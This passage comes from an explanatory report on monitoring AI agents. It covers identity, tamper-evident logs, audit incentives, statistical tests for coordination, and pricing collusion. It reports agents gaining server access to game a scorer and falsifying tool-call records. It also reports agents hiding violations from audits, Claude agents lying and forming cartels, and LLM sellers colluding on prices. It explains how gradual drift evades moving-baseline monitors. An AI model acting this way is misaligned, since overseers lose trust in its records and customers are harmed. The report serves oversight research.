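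If every platform receives the same code, platforms can combine their records to follow one person across the internet. But if the code differs by platform, only the intermediary can spot a false crowd spread across several of them. Neither option would stop a principal from registering fifteen shell companies or paying people to lend their identities.

Binding also threatens people with good reasons for anonymity, such as whistleblowers. Requiring it only above a threshold could limit the damage. Chan and colleagues note in *Visibility into AI Agents* that the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information on traders above a certain volume so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents might apply to large purchases but not to ordinary browsing. The ID proposal recommends limited experiments and would let agents without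 IDs keep using services, perhaps at a slower rate for financial transactions.

### What developers disclose

Most developers are far from offering any of this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten gave users detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool records. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit.

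Platforms have even less information. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Only seven agents published stable internet address ranges and browser labels that a website could use to recognise them, while traffic from six resembled ordinary human traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Some companies dispute that they should identify their agents. Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching pages for a user works just like a human assistant, and Amazon has threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet agent did not identify itself.

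The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, and only four developers gave substantive comments on their entries. A company may therefore keep detailed records that it has never mentioned in public. Almost all the agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so an investigator could get much of the missing data on reasoning and model versions from those three companies, if their contracts allow it.

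Common formats for agent activity are spreading faster than common ways to identify agents. Twenty of the agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. Six, all of them business products, support the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers exchange tasks and messages. Both protocols make activity easier to log in a consistent form, but neither requires the companies at each end to keep or share the logs.

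Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard for automated visitors to websites, builds on the same kind of signature that ChatGPT Agent uses. It would help a site recognise an agent's operator, but it would not solve the problem of false crowds.

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does, both within a system and between systems. It can attach one trace number to every step of a job, and its conventions for generative AI set common names for details such as the model used and the tool called. If the buyer's agent, the marketplace and a supplier's agent all passed on the trace number, an investigator could follow their negotiation from start to finish. But the number would not connect twenty suppliers that had never dealt with each other directly.

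*AI Identity* (2026), a review published in April, found no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegation, from the person who gives an agent authority to any other agents that receive some of it. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards as a gap, and their proposed controls depend on filling it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) tries to fill part of the gap by requiring every agent to have a persistent identifier and a named human owner. It relates these requirements to the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, but they remain a proposal.

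Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* points out that other fields had decades to agree on what to log. It reports that tools for directly editing files, running code or making financial transactions grew from 27% of agents' tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The way European law divides responsibility may not help, because Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, the companies that build on their models, and deployers.

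### Making changes to a log visible

A log is poor evidence if the agents it covers can rewrite it. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the server that carried their messages, so they could have altered a record kept only on that server. A hash chain can reveal later changes. It uses a hash function to give each entry a short fingerprint, computed from the entry's data and the previous entry's fingerprint.

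Suppose a log holds three prices, each with a fingerprint made by a toy rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds the new price, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first price, the previous fingerprint is set to zero. An agent later changes the first price from $400 to $410 to hide how much it raised its price.

| Entry | Original price | Original fingerprint | Price after tampering | New fingerprint |
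|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $400 | 400 | $410 | 410 |
| 2 | $420 | 856 | $420 | 169 |
| 3 | $450 | 67 | $450 | 704 |

The agent changed one entry, which changed all three fingerprints. If the marketplace had earlier sent the final fingerprint, 67, to an outside auditor, the auditor would recalculate the chain, get 704 and know that someone had altered the log. Without that outside copy, an agent with full control of the log could replace every fingerprint and leave no sign. This rule is so simple that an agent could also find other prices that produce 67. Real systems use cryptographic functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make that infeasible.

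Companies can share fingerprints of their logs without sharing the logs. Twenty rival suppliers could each send the marketplace a fingerprint every hour, and hand over the prices and messages only if an investigation required them. The fingerprints would make it hard for suppliers to edit the logs in the meantime without detection.

A hash chain can't detect an entry that was false from the start. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their tool-call records, and a chain built from those records would have preserved the falsehoods. A second record made by someone else gives better protection. If an agent's transcript contains a harmless search while the platform's log contains a purchase at the same moment, at least one of them is wrong. *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* (Nordqvist, 2026) lists logs outside the agent's permissions among the controls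 a business might consider.

### When more audits lead to better concealment

The reliability of records also affects how agents behave when they expect an audit. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) models an agent that can follow the rules, or break them and put effort into hiding what it did. The provider decides how often to audit and how heavily the agent's training objective penalises a violation.

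Suppose breaking a rule would gain one agent 10 points and another 5. An audit always detects an open violation, and the agent then loses 20 points. Either agent can give up 4 points to conceal the violation, which lowers an audit's chance of detecting it to one in five. If the provider audits 20% of runs, both agents do best to break the rule openly, because their expected penalty is then only 4 points, which leaves the first agent with 6 points and the second with 1.

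Suppose the provider raises the audit rate to 50%. An open violation now has an expected penalty of 10 points, and concealment is no longer worthwhile for the second agent, so it follows the rules. The first agent switches to concealment. It loses 4 points hiding the violation and expects to lose another 2 in penalties, but still has a net gain of 4. The provider has deterred one agent, but now catches the other only 10% of the time instead of 20%. Gans and Holden show that this can happen more generally, and that the remaining violator can also do more harm to third parties. A monitor that sees fewer alarms after increasing its audits should not assume that violations have fallen by the same proportion.

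A larger penalty can still deter the first agent. If it conceals evidence, it gains 6 points and has a one-in-five chance of being caught in an audit, so the penalty multiplied by the audit rate must reach 30. A penalty of 100 points would require auditing 30% of runs, and one of 3,000 points would require auditing only 1%. But if the agent could give up 6 points to erase all the evidence, it would keep the other 4, whatever the penalty and however frequent the audits.

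Rare audits can deter every type of agent in the model only if evidence survives attempts to conceal it, agents cannot learn beforehand which runs the provider will audit, and the provider can impose a penalty larger than the loss of the task's reward. If agents can find out about audits with some effort, the provider has to keep auditing above a minimum rate, however large the penalty.

Gans and Holden apply this to the Hugging Face attack and conclude that the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' observed attempts to alter it, but that the other two conditions failed. The worst outcome the agents expected was losing credit for the task. Stopping also earned no credit, so they had nothing to lose by making an unauthorised attempt at a task they could not solve legitimately. The scoring method was fixed in advance, which gave the agents a reason to investigate it. One remedy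 is to give agents some credit for stopping when they cannot complete a task legitimately.

The model assumes that agents understand the odds of an audit and choose whatever gives them the best expected score. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into the objective may not change what a real agent prefers, and that an agent may give up nothing by concealing its behaviour if it uses the provider's resources to do so. They derive their results mathematically and, as Nordqvist points out, do not measure how often deployed agents behave this way.

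Groups could make the conditions harder to meet. OpenAI's agents shared what they learned about the scorer, so one agent's investigation could help hundreds of others with little extra effort on their part. The model also assumes that the provider controls the agent's objective, which a marketplace does not. The marketplace can ban a supplier's agent or withhold its earnings, but that may do little to deter a supplier that can open another account.

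## Testing activity records for coordination

A monitor with complete records still has to work out whether agents are acting alike by chance, because of a common cause, or because they influence one another. Suppose 1,000 agents use a website, and on an ordinary day each has a 1% chance of visiting one obscure page. The page should get about 10 visits a day. If the agents act independently, the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count normally varies, is

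$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}=\sqrt{1000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 3.1$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $p$ is each agent's chance of a visit.

One day 50 agents visit the page. That is almost 13 standard deviations above the expected number, which would practically never happen by chance. But suppose the deployer had given all the agents a new prompt that morning, and the prompt raised each agent's chance of a visit to 5%. Then 50 visits would be the expected number, even though no agent had influenced another.

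More elaborate tests follow the same steps as this one:

1. Choose what to compare, such as the pages agents visit or the times at which they change prices.
2. Build a baseline, the pattern of activity to expect when nothing unusual is happening. Here it was 10 visits a day.
3. Measure how similar the agents' actions are, or how well some actions predict others.
4. Compare the result with a null model, a description of how the records would look without coordination.
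5. Correct for the number of comparisons, since a search through millions of pairs will turn up some striking coincidences.
6. Look for a common cause that could explain whatever remains.

### Accounts that do the same things

Researchers developed many of these tests to find coordinated accounts on social media. In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) start by guessing what coordinated accounts would do, such as repost the same messages. They count how often each account took each action, link the accounts whose records are most alike, and inspect the resulting clusters by hand. This method can link two accounts that have never been in contact.

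Two accounts that both visit a popular page have little in common, so the method gives rare items more weight. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use this weight for an item $j$ that $n_j$ out of $N$ accounts used:

$$\mathrm{idf}_j=\ln\left(1+\frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

They multiply the number of times account $a$ used the item by this weight to get $x_{aj}$. The similarity of accounts $a$ and $b$ is then

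$$s_{ab}=\frac{\sum_j x_{aj}x_{bj}}{\sqrt{\sum_j x_{aj}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j x_{bj}^2}}$$

which is 0 if the accounts share no items and 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions. Suppose a site has 1,000 accounts. A popular page with 900 visitors gets a weight of 0.75, and an obscure page with three visitors gets 5.8. Take two accounts that each visit one popular page and one obscure page. If they share only the popular page, their similarity is about 0.02. If they share only the obscure one, it is 0.98.

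Pacheco and colleagues tried their method on five kinds of behaviour on Twitter. In tweets from around the time of the 2018 US midterm elections, they found 1,809 accounts that had posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags as another account on the same day. The largest group on one day contained 404 accounts, all using an app that tweeted at President Trump on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. These users may never have influenced one another. Their hashtags matched because the same software was responding to the same events for all of them, and agents with a shared prompt would match in much the same way.

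In other cases, Pacheco and colleagues kept the 0.5% or 1% of links with the highest similarity. A rule like that always leaves some links, even if nobody coordinated. They left null models for future work, and Silva and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, have since built one. It preserves how active each account is and how popular each item is, but randomises which account used which item. If $B$ random versions of a pair's records produce $b$ similarities at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

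$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}$$

A low p-value means that two accounts would rarely be this similar under the null model. In data on an influence operation from Cuba, Silva and colleagues compared two pairs of accounts with almost the same similarity, about 0.74, which a fixed cut-off would have treated alike. The less active pair had a p-value below 0.01, while the more active pair's was above 0.9 because two very active accounts would share many popular hashtags anyway.

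Silva and colleagues tested several versions of the method on nine sets of accounts that a platform had attributed to state influence operations, mixed with ordinary accounts. On average, the best version ranked an operation's account as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Results varied widely between operations. The method was almost perfect on one Venezuelan operation but scored only 34% on one Iranian operation, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. The null model doesn't account for shared interests, so people who follow the same topic can look coordinated.

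The method also needs a fair amount of activity from each account. Silva and colleagues required at least ten relevant posts, among other conditions, which left 124 of the 699 accounts in one Chinese operation. Many AI agents run for only a few hours. A filter like this would remove an agent that wrote one message for other agents and then stopped.

### Actions that come too close together

Timing can reveal coordination that a list of visited pages would miss. One simple measure counts the pairs of actions that different agents took on the same page within a time window $W$:

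$$T=\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}[a_i\neq a_j]\;\mathbf{1}[g_i=g_j]\;\mathbf{1}[\,|t_i-t_j|\le W\,]$$

Here $a_i$, $g_i$ and $t_i$ are the agent, page and time of action $i$, and each bracket counts as 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not. The monitor then shuffles the timestamps many times, recalculates $T$ after each shuffle, and finds the p-value as before.

*Setting the clock* (2026) notes that many network methods count two actions as joint only if both fall within the same time window. Pacheco and colleagues chose a 30-minute window to find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies together, since longer windows produced many false matches and shorter ones found too few matches. Daily totals would probably be too coarse for agents, because *MoltGraph* (2026) found that a large share of coordinated episodes on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, lasted less than 24 hours.

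How a monitor shuffles the timestamps matters even more. Suppose two agents are each active in 8 of a day's 48 half-hour periods, and 6 of those periods coincide. If each agent could have been active at any time of day, the chance of at least that much overlap is about 1 in 17,000. If both work only during the same eight office hours, they have just 16 periods to choose from, and the chance is about 1 in 15. A shuffle that moves actions outside office hours would therefore make overlap caused by a shared schedule look like coordination.

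*Dynamics of Disagreement* (2016), a study of Wikipedia editors, shuffles records within each editor's own activity, which preserves the editors' daily rhythms and the bursts of editing that follow news events. AI agents on Moltbook act on a regular schedule known as a heartbeat, and *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses the regularity of their posts to tell autonomous agents from those that people are prompting. A thousand agents whose heartbeats fall on the hour would post at the same time without any contact, so a monitor should shift their records only by whole heartbeats. Shuffling still can't account for a shared event that the monitor doesn't know about.

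Such a test can appear to give strong evidence of coordination because of how the data were filtered. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) analysed the public wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers. The test looked at pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and shuffled the agents' names instead of the timestamps. The first attempt gave a p-value of about 0.0005, the lowest that 2,000 shuffles can give. This happened because Murtuza's program had already discarded every pair in which one agent made both edits. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs therefore came from different agents, and no shuffle could score higher than the real data.

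In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) came from different agents. This was significantly fewer than in the shuffled records, because agents tended to make several edits in a row to the same page. Yet the agents were plainly working together. By Murtuza's count, almost a third of their edits passed on or requested information. Shuffling the names breaks up each agent's editing session, so ordinary sessions will make agents look less coordinated than chance. A null model that kept each session whole and moved it in time would have suited the question better. Murtuza also acknowledges that the test had little power to detect moderate coordination among 606 agents.

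The results also depended on which pages were included and how page names were matched. Eight busy pages, including the wiki's front page, raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513, so Murtuza excluded them from this test but kept them in the rest of the analysis. The program initially matched none of the 5,217 deletions to the edits that came before them, because the page names were written differently in two files. After a correction, it matched 3,969. An investigator who missed the error might have concluded that the agents never reacted to deletions.

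### Groups that predict more than their members

Coordinated agents don't always do the same thing. Two sellers' agents that divide a market will behave differently from each other, and a search for similar accounts could miss them. Information theory offers a way to look for such patterns. The mutual information between two quantities $X$ and $Y$ measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

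$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The result is in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, uses it to test whether a group's present state predicts its future better than its members do separately:

$$S=I(V_t;V_{t+1})-\sum_{k=1}^{n}I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

$V_t$ is some measurement of the whole group at time $t$, and $X_{k,t}$ is what agent $k$ did at that time. Suppose two agents each choose between two markets every day. Each agent's choices look like coin flips, but the pair alternates daily between picking the same market and picking different ones. Whether they match today perfectly predicts whether they will match tomorrow, which gives 1 bit of information. Neither agent's own choice helps predict whether they will match tomorrow. The score is therefore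 $1-0-0=1$ bit, although each agent's record looks random.

Riedl tested the idea on groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent proposed a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others were playing. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If every agent reacts the same way, the group keeps overshooting, so it needs members who respond differently. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which agents had personalities and were also told to think about what the other agents might do.

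Riedl compared the scores with those from two kinds of shuffled data. One mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other shifted each agent's guesses in time, which preserved that agent's habits but broke its alignment with the rest. Average scores were above zero under all three sets of instructions. Only the groups whose agents were told to think about the other agents settled into a stable pattern, where the guesses of any three agents helped to predict the group's next error. However, these groups were not significantly more likely to hit the target.

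The results are less encouraging for judging a single suspicious group. Only about 3.5% of the groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence became overwhelming only when Riedl pooled all the groups, which can happen when many p-values are fairly low but few are very low. This version of the test can show that a prompt tends to produce coordinated groups, but it can't reliably identify an individual coordinated group. Part of the problem is that the records are short. Small samples inflate estimates of mutual information, and Riedl had to reduce each guess to high or low to limit this error.

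The score also misses simple imitation. Suppose the twenty suppliers' agents on the server marketplace all alternate between a high price and a low one in unison. Any one agent's price today predicts tomorrow's price, so the formula subtracts the same bit twenty times and gives $1-20=-19$. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that cloned or perfectly synchronised agents can supply only redundant information, which lowers this score. A fuller calculation separates redundant information from information that exists only in the group, but it becomes infeasible with six or more agents, so researchers usually analyse pairs or triples instead. A monitor could use the score to look for divided roles, but would still need a similarity test to catch agents that copy one another.

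### Detecting change when normal behaviour keeps changing

Another approach is to watch for a change in the group as a whole. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, put the same $M$ questions to every agent at regular intervals. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance between agent $n$ at time $t$ and agent $n'$ at time $t'$ is

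$$D=\frac{1}{M}\left\lVert \bar X_n^{(t)}-\bar X_{n'}^{(t')}\right\rVert$$

where $\bar X_n^{(t)}$ contains the agent's average answers at that time. From these distances they draw a map on which agents that answer alike lie close together. They then summarise the whole map at each moment as a single number, and raise an alarm if that number leaves the range

$$\hat\mu\pm k\hat\sigma$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over an earlier reference period. A common choice is $k=3$. With normally distributed readings, an hourly check would then produce about 24 false alarms a year.

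In Helm and colleagues' main experiment, five agents running on GPT-4o mini learned from one another about 50 questions, ten of which had answers that kept changing. With a fixed baseline, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Most of these disappeared when the researchers used only the most recent 200 readings as the baseline. But a moving baseline also adapts to harmful changes. When one agent suddenly began giving a planted answer, the chart detected it. When the agent changed gradually, the baseline moved with it and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy declined.

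Helm and colleagues repeated the test with up to 100,000 simplified agents that did not use a language model. In one simulation, 100 bad agents spread a false answer to 57% of the others without triggering more alarms than a clean network. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a moving baseline is always vulnerable to this kind of gradual change. They also conjecture that no monitor can ignore all legitimate learning and still catch every harmful drift. Keeping an old fixed baseline alongside the moving one would at least show how much the population had changed, and someone could then try to explain why.

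Real populations of agents will drift for more reasons than these. Providers update their models, deployers rewrite prompts, and agents come and go, so a marketplace that compared this month's activity with last year's might find that almost everything had changed. Comparing similar agents on the same day would often be more useful. If agents selling servers and agents selling office furniture run on the same model, and both groups change on the night of an update, the update is the likely cause. Helm and colleagues' method would be hard for a marketplace to use because it requires being able to question every agent. It also doesn't identify which agents caused a change.

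A deployer that runs all the agents can train a detector on their normal behaviour instead. In *LumiMAS*, Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025) recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each of several applications in which a few agents work together on a task such as planning a trip. They trained a neural network to compress the record of a run and then reconstruct it. The network learns to reconstruct normal runs well, so a large error suggests something unusual happened. The network uses both operating data, such as running time and the number of tool calls, and what the agents wrote.

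In tests where half the runs contained a failure or an attack, the combined detector was right 75% of the time on average. It caught 77% of the bad runs but also flagged 27% of the normal ones. It did best when a malicious web page had trapped agents in repeated work, which shows up clearly in the operating data. It did worse than chance when someone had planted false information in the agents' database, while a version that used only the text was right in 72% of those cases.

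False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where most runs are normal. If one run in 1,000 goes wrong, 100,000 runs would include 100 bad ones. LumiMAS would catch about 77 of them and raise nearly 27,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 350 would be real. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that reviews the alarms and removes about 60% of the false ones. If it never dismissed a real failure, about one in 140 of the remaining alarms would be real. The detector is fast, taking about 0.06 seconds per run, compared with more than eight seconds for the quickest method based on a language model. It needs retraining when a deployer replaces the agents' tools. Solomon and colleagues tested it on errors and attacks, so its ability to detect collusion is unknown. If agents were already colluding in the training runs, the detector would learn to treat collusion as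 normal.

### Fifty million pairs

A search for coordinated pairs can also produce many false positives. Among 10,000 agents there are about 50 million possible pairs, so a test that wrongly flags only one independent pair in 100,000 will still wrongly flag about 500.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm by the number of tests. To keep that risk at 5% over 50 million pairs, a monitor would flag only pairs with a p-value below one in a billion. Silva and colleagues use 100,000 random draws for each comparison, so their p-values can't fall below about one in 100,000. A monitor using their method would need around a billion draws per comparison to reach that threshold, and many coordinated pairs would still fail the test. Silva and colleagues don't correct for multiple comparisons. They multiply p-values across indicators and partners,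 and say that the results serve to rank accounts and are no longer true p-values.

Alternatively, a monitor can accept some false links and estimate how many there are. If 2,000 pairs pass a threshold that 500 would pass by chance alone, about a quarter of the links are probably false. The monitor can also check whether the links cluster. A group of 20 agents contains 190 pairs, and if false links were spread at random, such a group would contain 0.002 of them on average. If most of the 190 pairs were linked, that would need another explanation.

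Avoiding the search is often better. The marketplace could use June's records to pick out twenty suspicious suppliers, then test only that group on July's records, which replaces 50 million tests with one. Using separate months wouldn't work for agents that exist for a day, but a monitor could still set aside half of the day's records for the second test.

### Why agents that never met behave alike

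False links are more likely between agents that share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, especially if they have the same developer or a similar design. Two Meta models gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. More accurate models also had more errors in common, so assuming that agents act independently may become less realistic as models improve.

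Using models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models' legal knowledge and found that those that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate how alike the models are, since an unexpected event makes any group of forecasters wrong in the same direction. But agents from three rival companies could still make the same bad bet on the same day without any contact.

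Even a slight correlation can undermine the test of the obscure page. If every two agents' decisions have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the number of visits becomes

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho]}$$

| Correlation between two agents' decisions | Standard deviation of daily visits | Distance of 50 visits from the expected 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 12.7 standard deviations |
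| 0.01 | 10.4 | 3.8 standard deviations |
| 0.05 | 22.5 | 1.8 standard deviations |

A correlation of only 0.05 would be hard to notice between any two agents, but it is enough to make 50 visits unremarkable. The monitor can measure how much the daily count varied over the past few months and use that figure in place of 3.1, without knowing where the correlation comes from. This accounts for causes that agents share every day, but not for new ones, such as a prompt that the deployer changed that morning.

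Determining whether agents influenced one another or responded to a new common cause usually requires an intervention. Suppose the deployer suspects that its agents are directing one another to the page through a shared message board. It could block the board for 500 agents chosen at random and leave access unchanged for the other 500. If the new prompt explains the visits, each half should make about 25. If the agents with access make 45 visits and the others make 5, the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because both halves received it. The deployer can check the result, without assuming that the agents are independent, by repeatedly reshuffling which agents it labels as blocked and seeing how often so uneven a split appears.

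The deployer could also run new copies of the agents separately, with the same model and prompt. If 5% of the isolated copies visit the page, the model and prompt are enough to explain the visits. The deployer could instead give the new prompt to only half the agents and check whether visits are more common in that half. Riedl's experiment used this approach with groups that differed only in their instructions, so Riedl could attribute the differences in coordination to the instructions.

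In such experiments, agents without access to the board may still hear about the page from agents with access, which would make the board look less important than it is. A marketplace can change what it shows to suppliers' agents, but it can't change their prompts or run copies of them. Outside researchers can rarely intervene, so they usually have to rely on changes that other people happen to make.

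The wiki moderator's deletions were one such change. Murtuza found that pages received an average of 0.6 fewer edits in the week after a deletion than in the week before, a difference far too consistent to be chance. The deletions may have discouraged the agents, although 53 agents recreated deleted pages. But activity might have fallen anyway, because the moderator probably deleted pages soon after agents had been busy on them. If the moderator had delayed some deletions at random, Murtuza could have tested whether the deletions caused the fall.

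### Sudden jumps in what a group can do

All these tests look for unusual behaviour. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose also watching for unusual ability. They argue that artificial general intelligence, a system that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as a group of less capable agents with complementary skills. Testing each agent separately would not reveal it.

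One proposal is to track the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete and how quickly new collaborations lead to new abilities. Monitors would also map which agents interact and look for stable, closely connected subgroups, called "intelligence cores". A sudden jump in problem-solving would be most worrying if the group was also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely. Because the change might be gradual, monitors would follow trends as well as set thresholds. They would keep the exact triggers secret, because agents might learn to stay just below a known limit.

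Tomašev and colleagues do not test the proposal, and it would be difficult to choose a baseline for it. Large groups will solve some hard problems merely by making more attempts. If an agent has a 1% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent agents solves it is

$$1-(1-0.01)^n$$

which is 63% for 100 agents. In the test of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5%. The models weren't working together, and a majority vote among them scored only 84.3%. So a monitor should compare a group with the same number of agents working separately on the same budget. This comparison can deflate an impressive result, as it did in Anthropic's test of agents searching for software vulnerabilities.

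A monitor would also need to know which agents were working together and whether they had succeeded, and in an open environment nobody has all of this information. It would be much easier to get inside one company's tests. If dozens of agents had begun to pass ExploitGym's unsolved tasks on the same afternoon, OpenAI would have had good reason to look for contact between the runs. But the agents might only have found a way to fool the scorer.

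## Auditing pricing and bidding agents for collusion

A test for coordination might show that the suppliers' agents on the server marketplace move their prices together, but not whether buyers pay too much as a result. To judge that, economists compare the prices with the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing its own price alone, and the monopoly price, which a single owner of all the sellers would charge. If prices stay well above the competitive level, the sellers may be keeping them high together, or some may be pricing badly.

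### How prices stay high without messages

Suppose two sellers each pay \$4 for a unit and compete for 100 buyers, who choose the cheaper offer and split evenly if prices are equal. Prices are in whole dollars. If both sellers charge \$8, each sells 50 units and earns \$200. Either could cut its price to \$7, win all the buyers and earn \$300. But if the rival then drops to \$5 and the price-cutter has to match it, each earns only \$50 a round until prices recover. In a single round like that, the price-cutter earns \$150 less than it would have at \$8, which outweighs the \$100 it gained. An agent that has learned this from past prices will stay at \$8 without exchanging any messages.

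Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave the first clear simulation of algorithmic collusion in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two copies of Q-learning, an algorithm that learns by trial and error how much each action tends to earn, competed in a simulated market. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), each copy learned to answer a price cut with a disproportionately large cut of its own, and the threat of a price war kept prices high. Nobody had programmed the copies to do this. Some economists doubt how general the result is. Den Boer and colleagues re-examined the algorithm in 2022 and found too little evidence that it systematically learns to collude. Q-learning also needs long and costly training, which makes it unattractive to real sellers.

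Language models can keep prices above the competitive level without being trained to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents run competing firms for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two prompts. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves. Both prompts included an instruction to maximise long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. One added a warning against undermining profitability, and the other added that lower prices usually sell more. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts, but they were higher under the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's.

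To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so such plans were at least part of the cause. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the results also hold for GPT-5.2, and agents behave similarly in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid.

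A newer experiment, *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put small, cheap models from four companies into markets with four sellers. It tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 rounds. The table shows averages over the last 50 rounds for some of these combinations. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, and the last column shows how far profits had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

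| Market | Average price | Share of the possible gain from collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0% |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 100% |
| Four Claude sellers | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini sellers | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT sellers | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT markets had the highest prices, but on average their sellers earned less than they would have by competing, because so many buyers had left. Customers were worse off, but this is hard to call collusion. Even agents that write about cooperating may not profit from it. Four of the Gemini markets got stuck at 3.00, every agent's opening price. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

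The mix of models also seems to matter, although neither mixed market in the table differs significantly from the single-model markets after correcting for testing seven mixtures. In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices high, while DeepSeek and Claude charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. An investigator who assumed that the most profitable seller had led the others would probably identify the wrong leader.

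Training can also make agents collude. Anderson reports that Claude agents lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to make Claude resistant to hostile agents. When it left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Anderson gives no prices, so it is unclear how much the cartels would have cost customers.

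Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises an experiment in which a prompt prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but an external enforcement mechanism did.

### Measuring regret

Enforcement needs a test that works even when there is no agreement to find. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose one that uses a single seller's records. The auditor looks for profit that the seller left on the table and that a competing seller would have taken. If the seller's cost per unit is $c$, and it would have sold $x_t(p)$ units at price $p$ in round $t$, its profit would have been

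$$u_t(p)=(p-c)\,x_t(p)$$

Regret compares the prices the seller actually charged, $p_t$, with the best single price it could have charged throughout:

$$R=\max_p\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(p)-u_t(p_t)\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds. The calculation holds the rivals' prices fixed. In the example, each seller earns \$200 at a price of \$8. Charging \$7 would have won all 100 buyers and earned \$300, so the regret is \$100. The seller might object that its rival would have retaliated in the next round. The auditor ignores this objection, because the threat of retaliation is what keeps the price high.

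| Price both sellers charge | Profit for each | Profit from undercutting by \$1 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$8 | \$200 | \$300 | \$100 |
| \$7 | \$150 | \$200 | \$50 |
| \$6 | \$100 | \$100 | \$0 |

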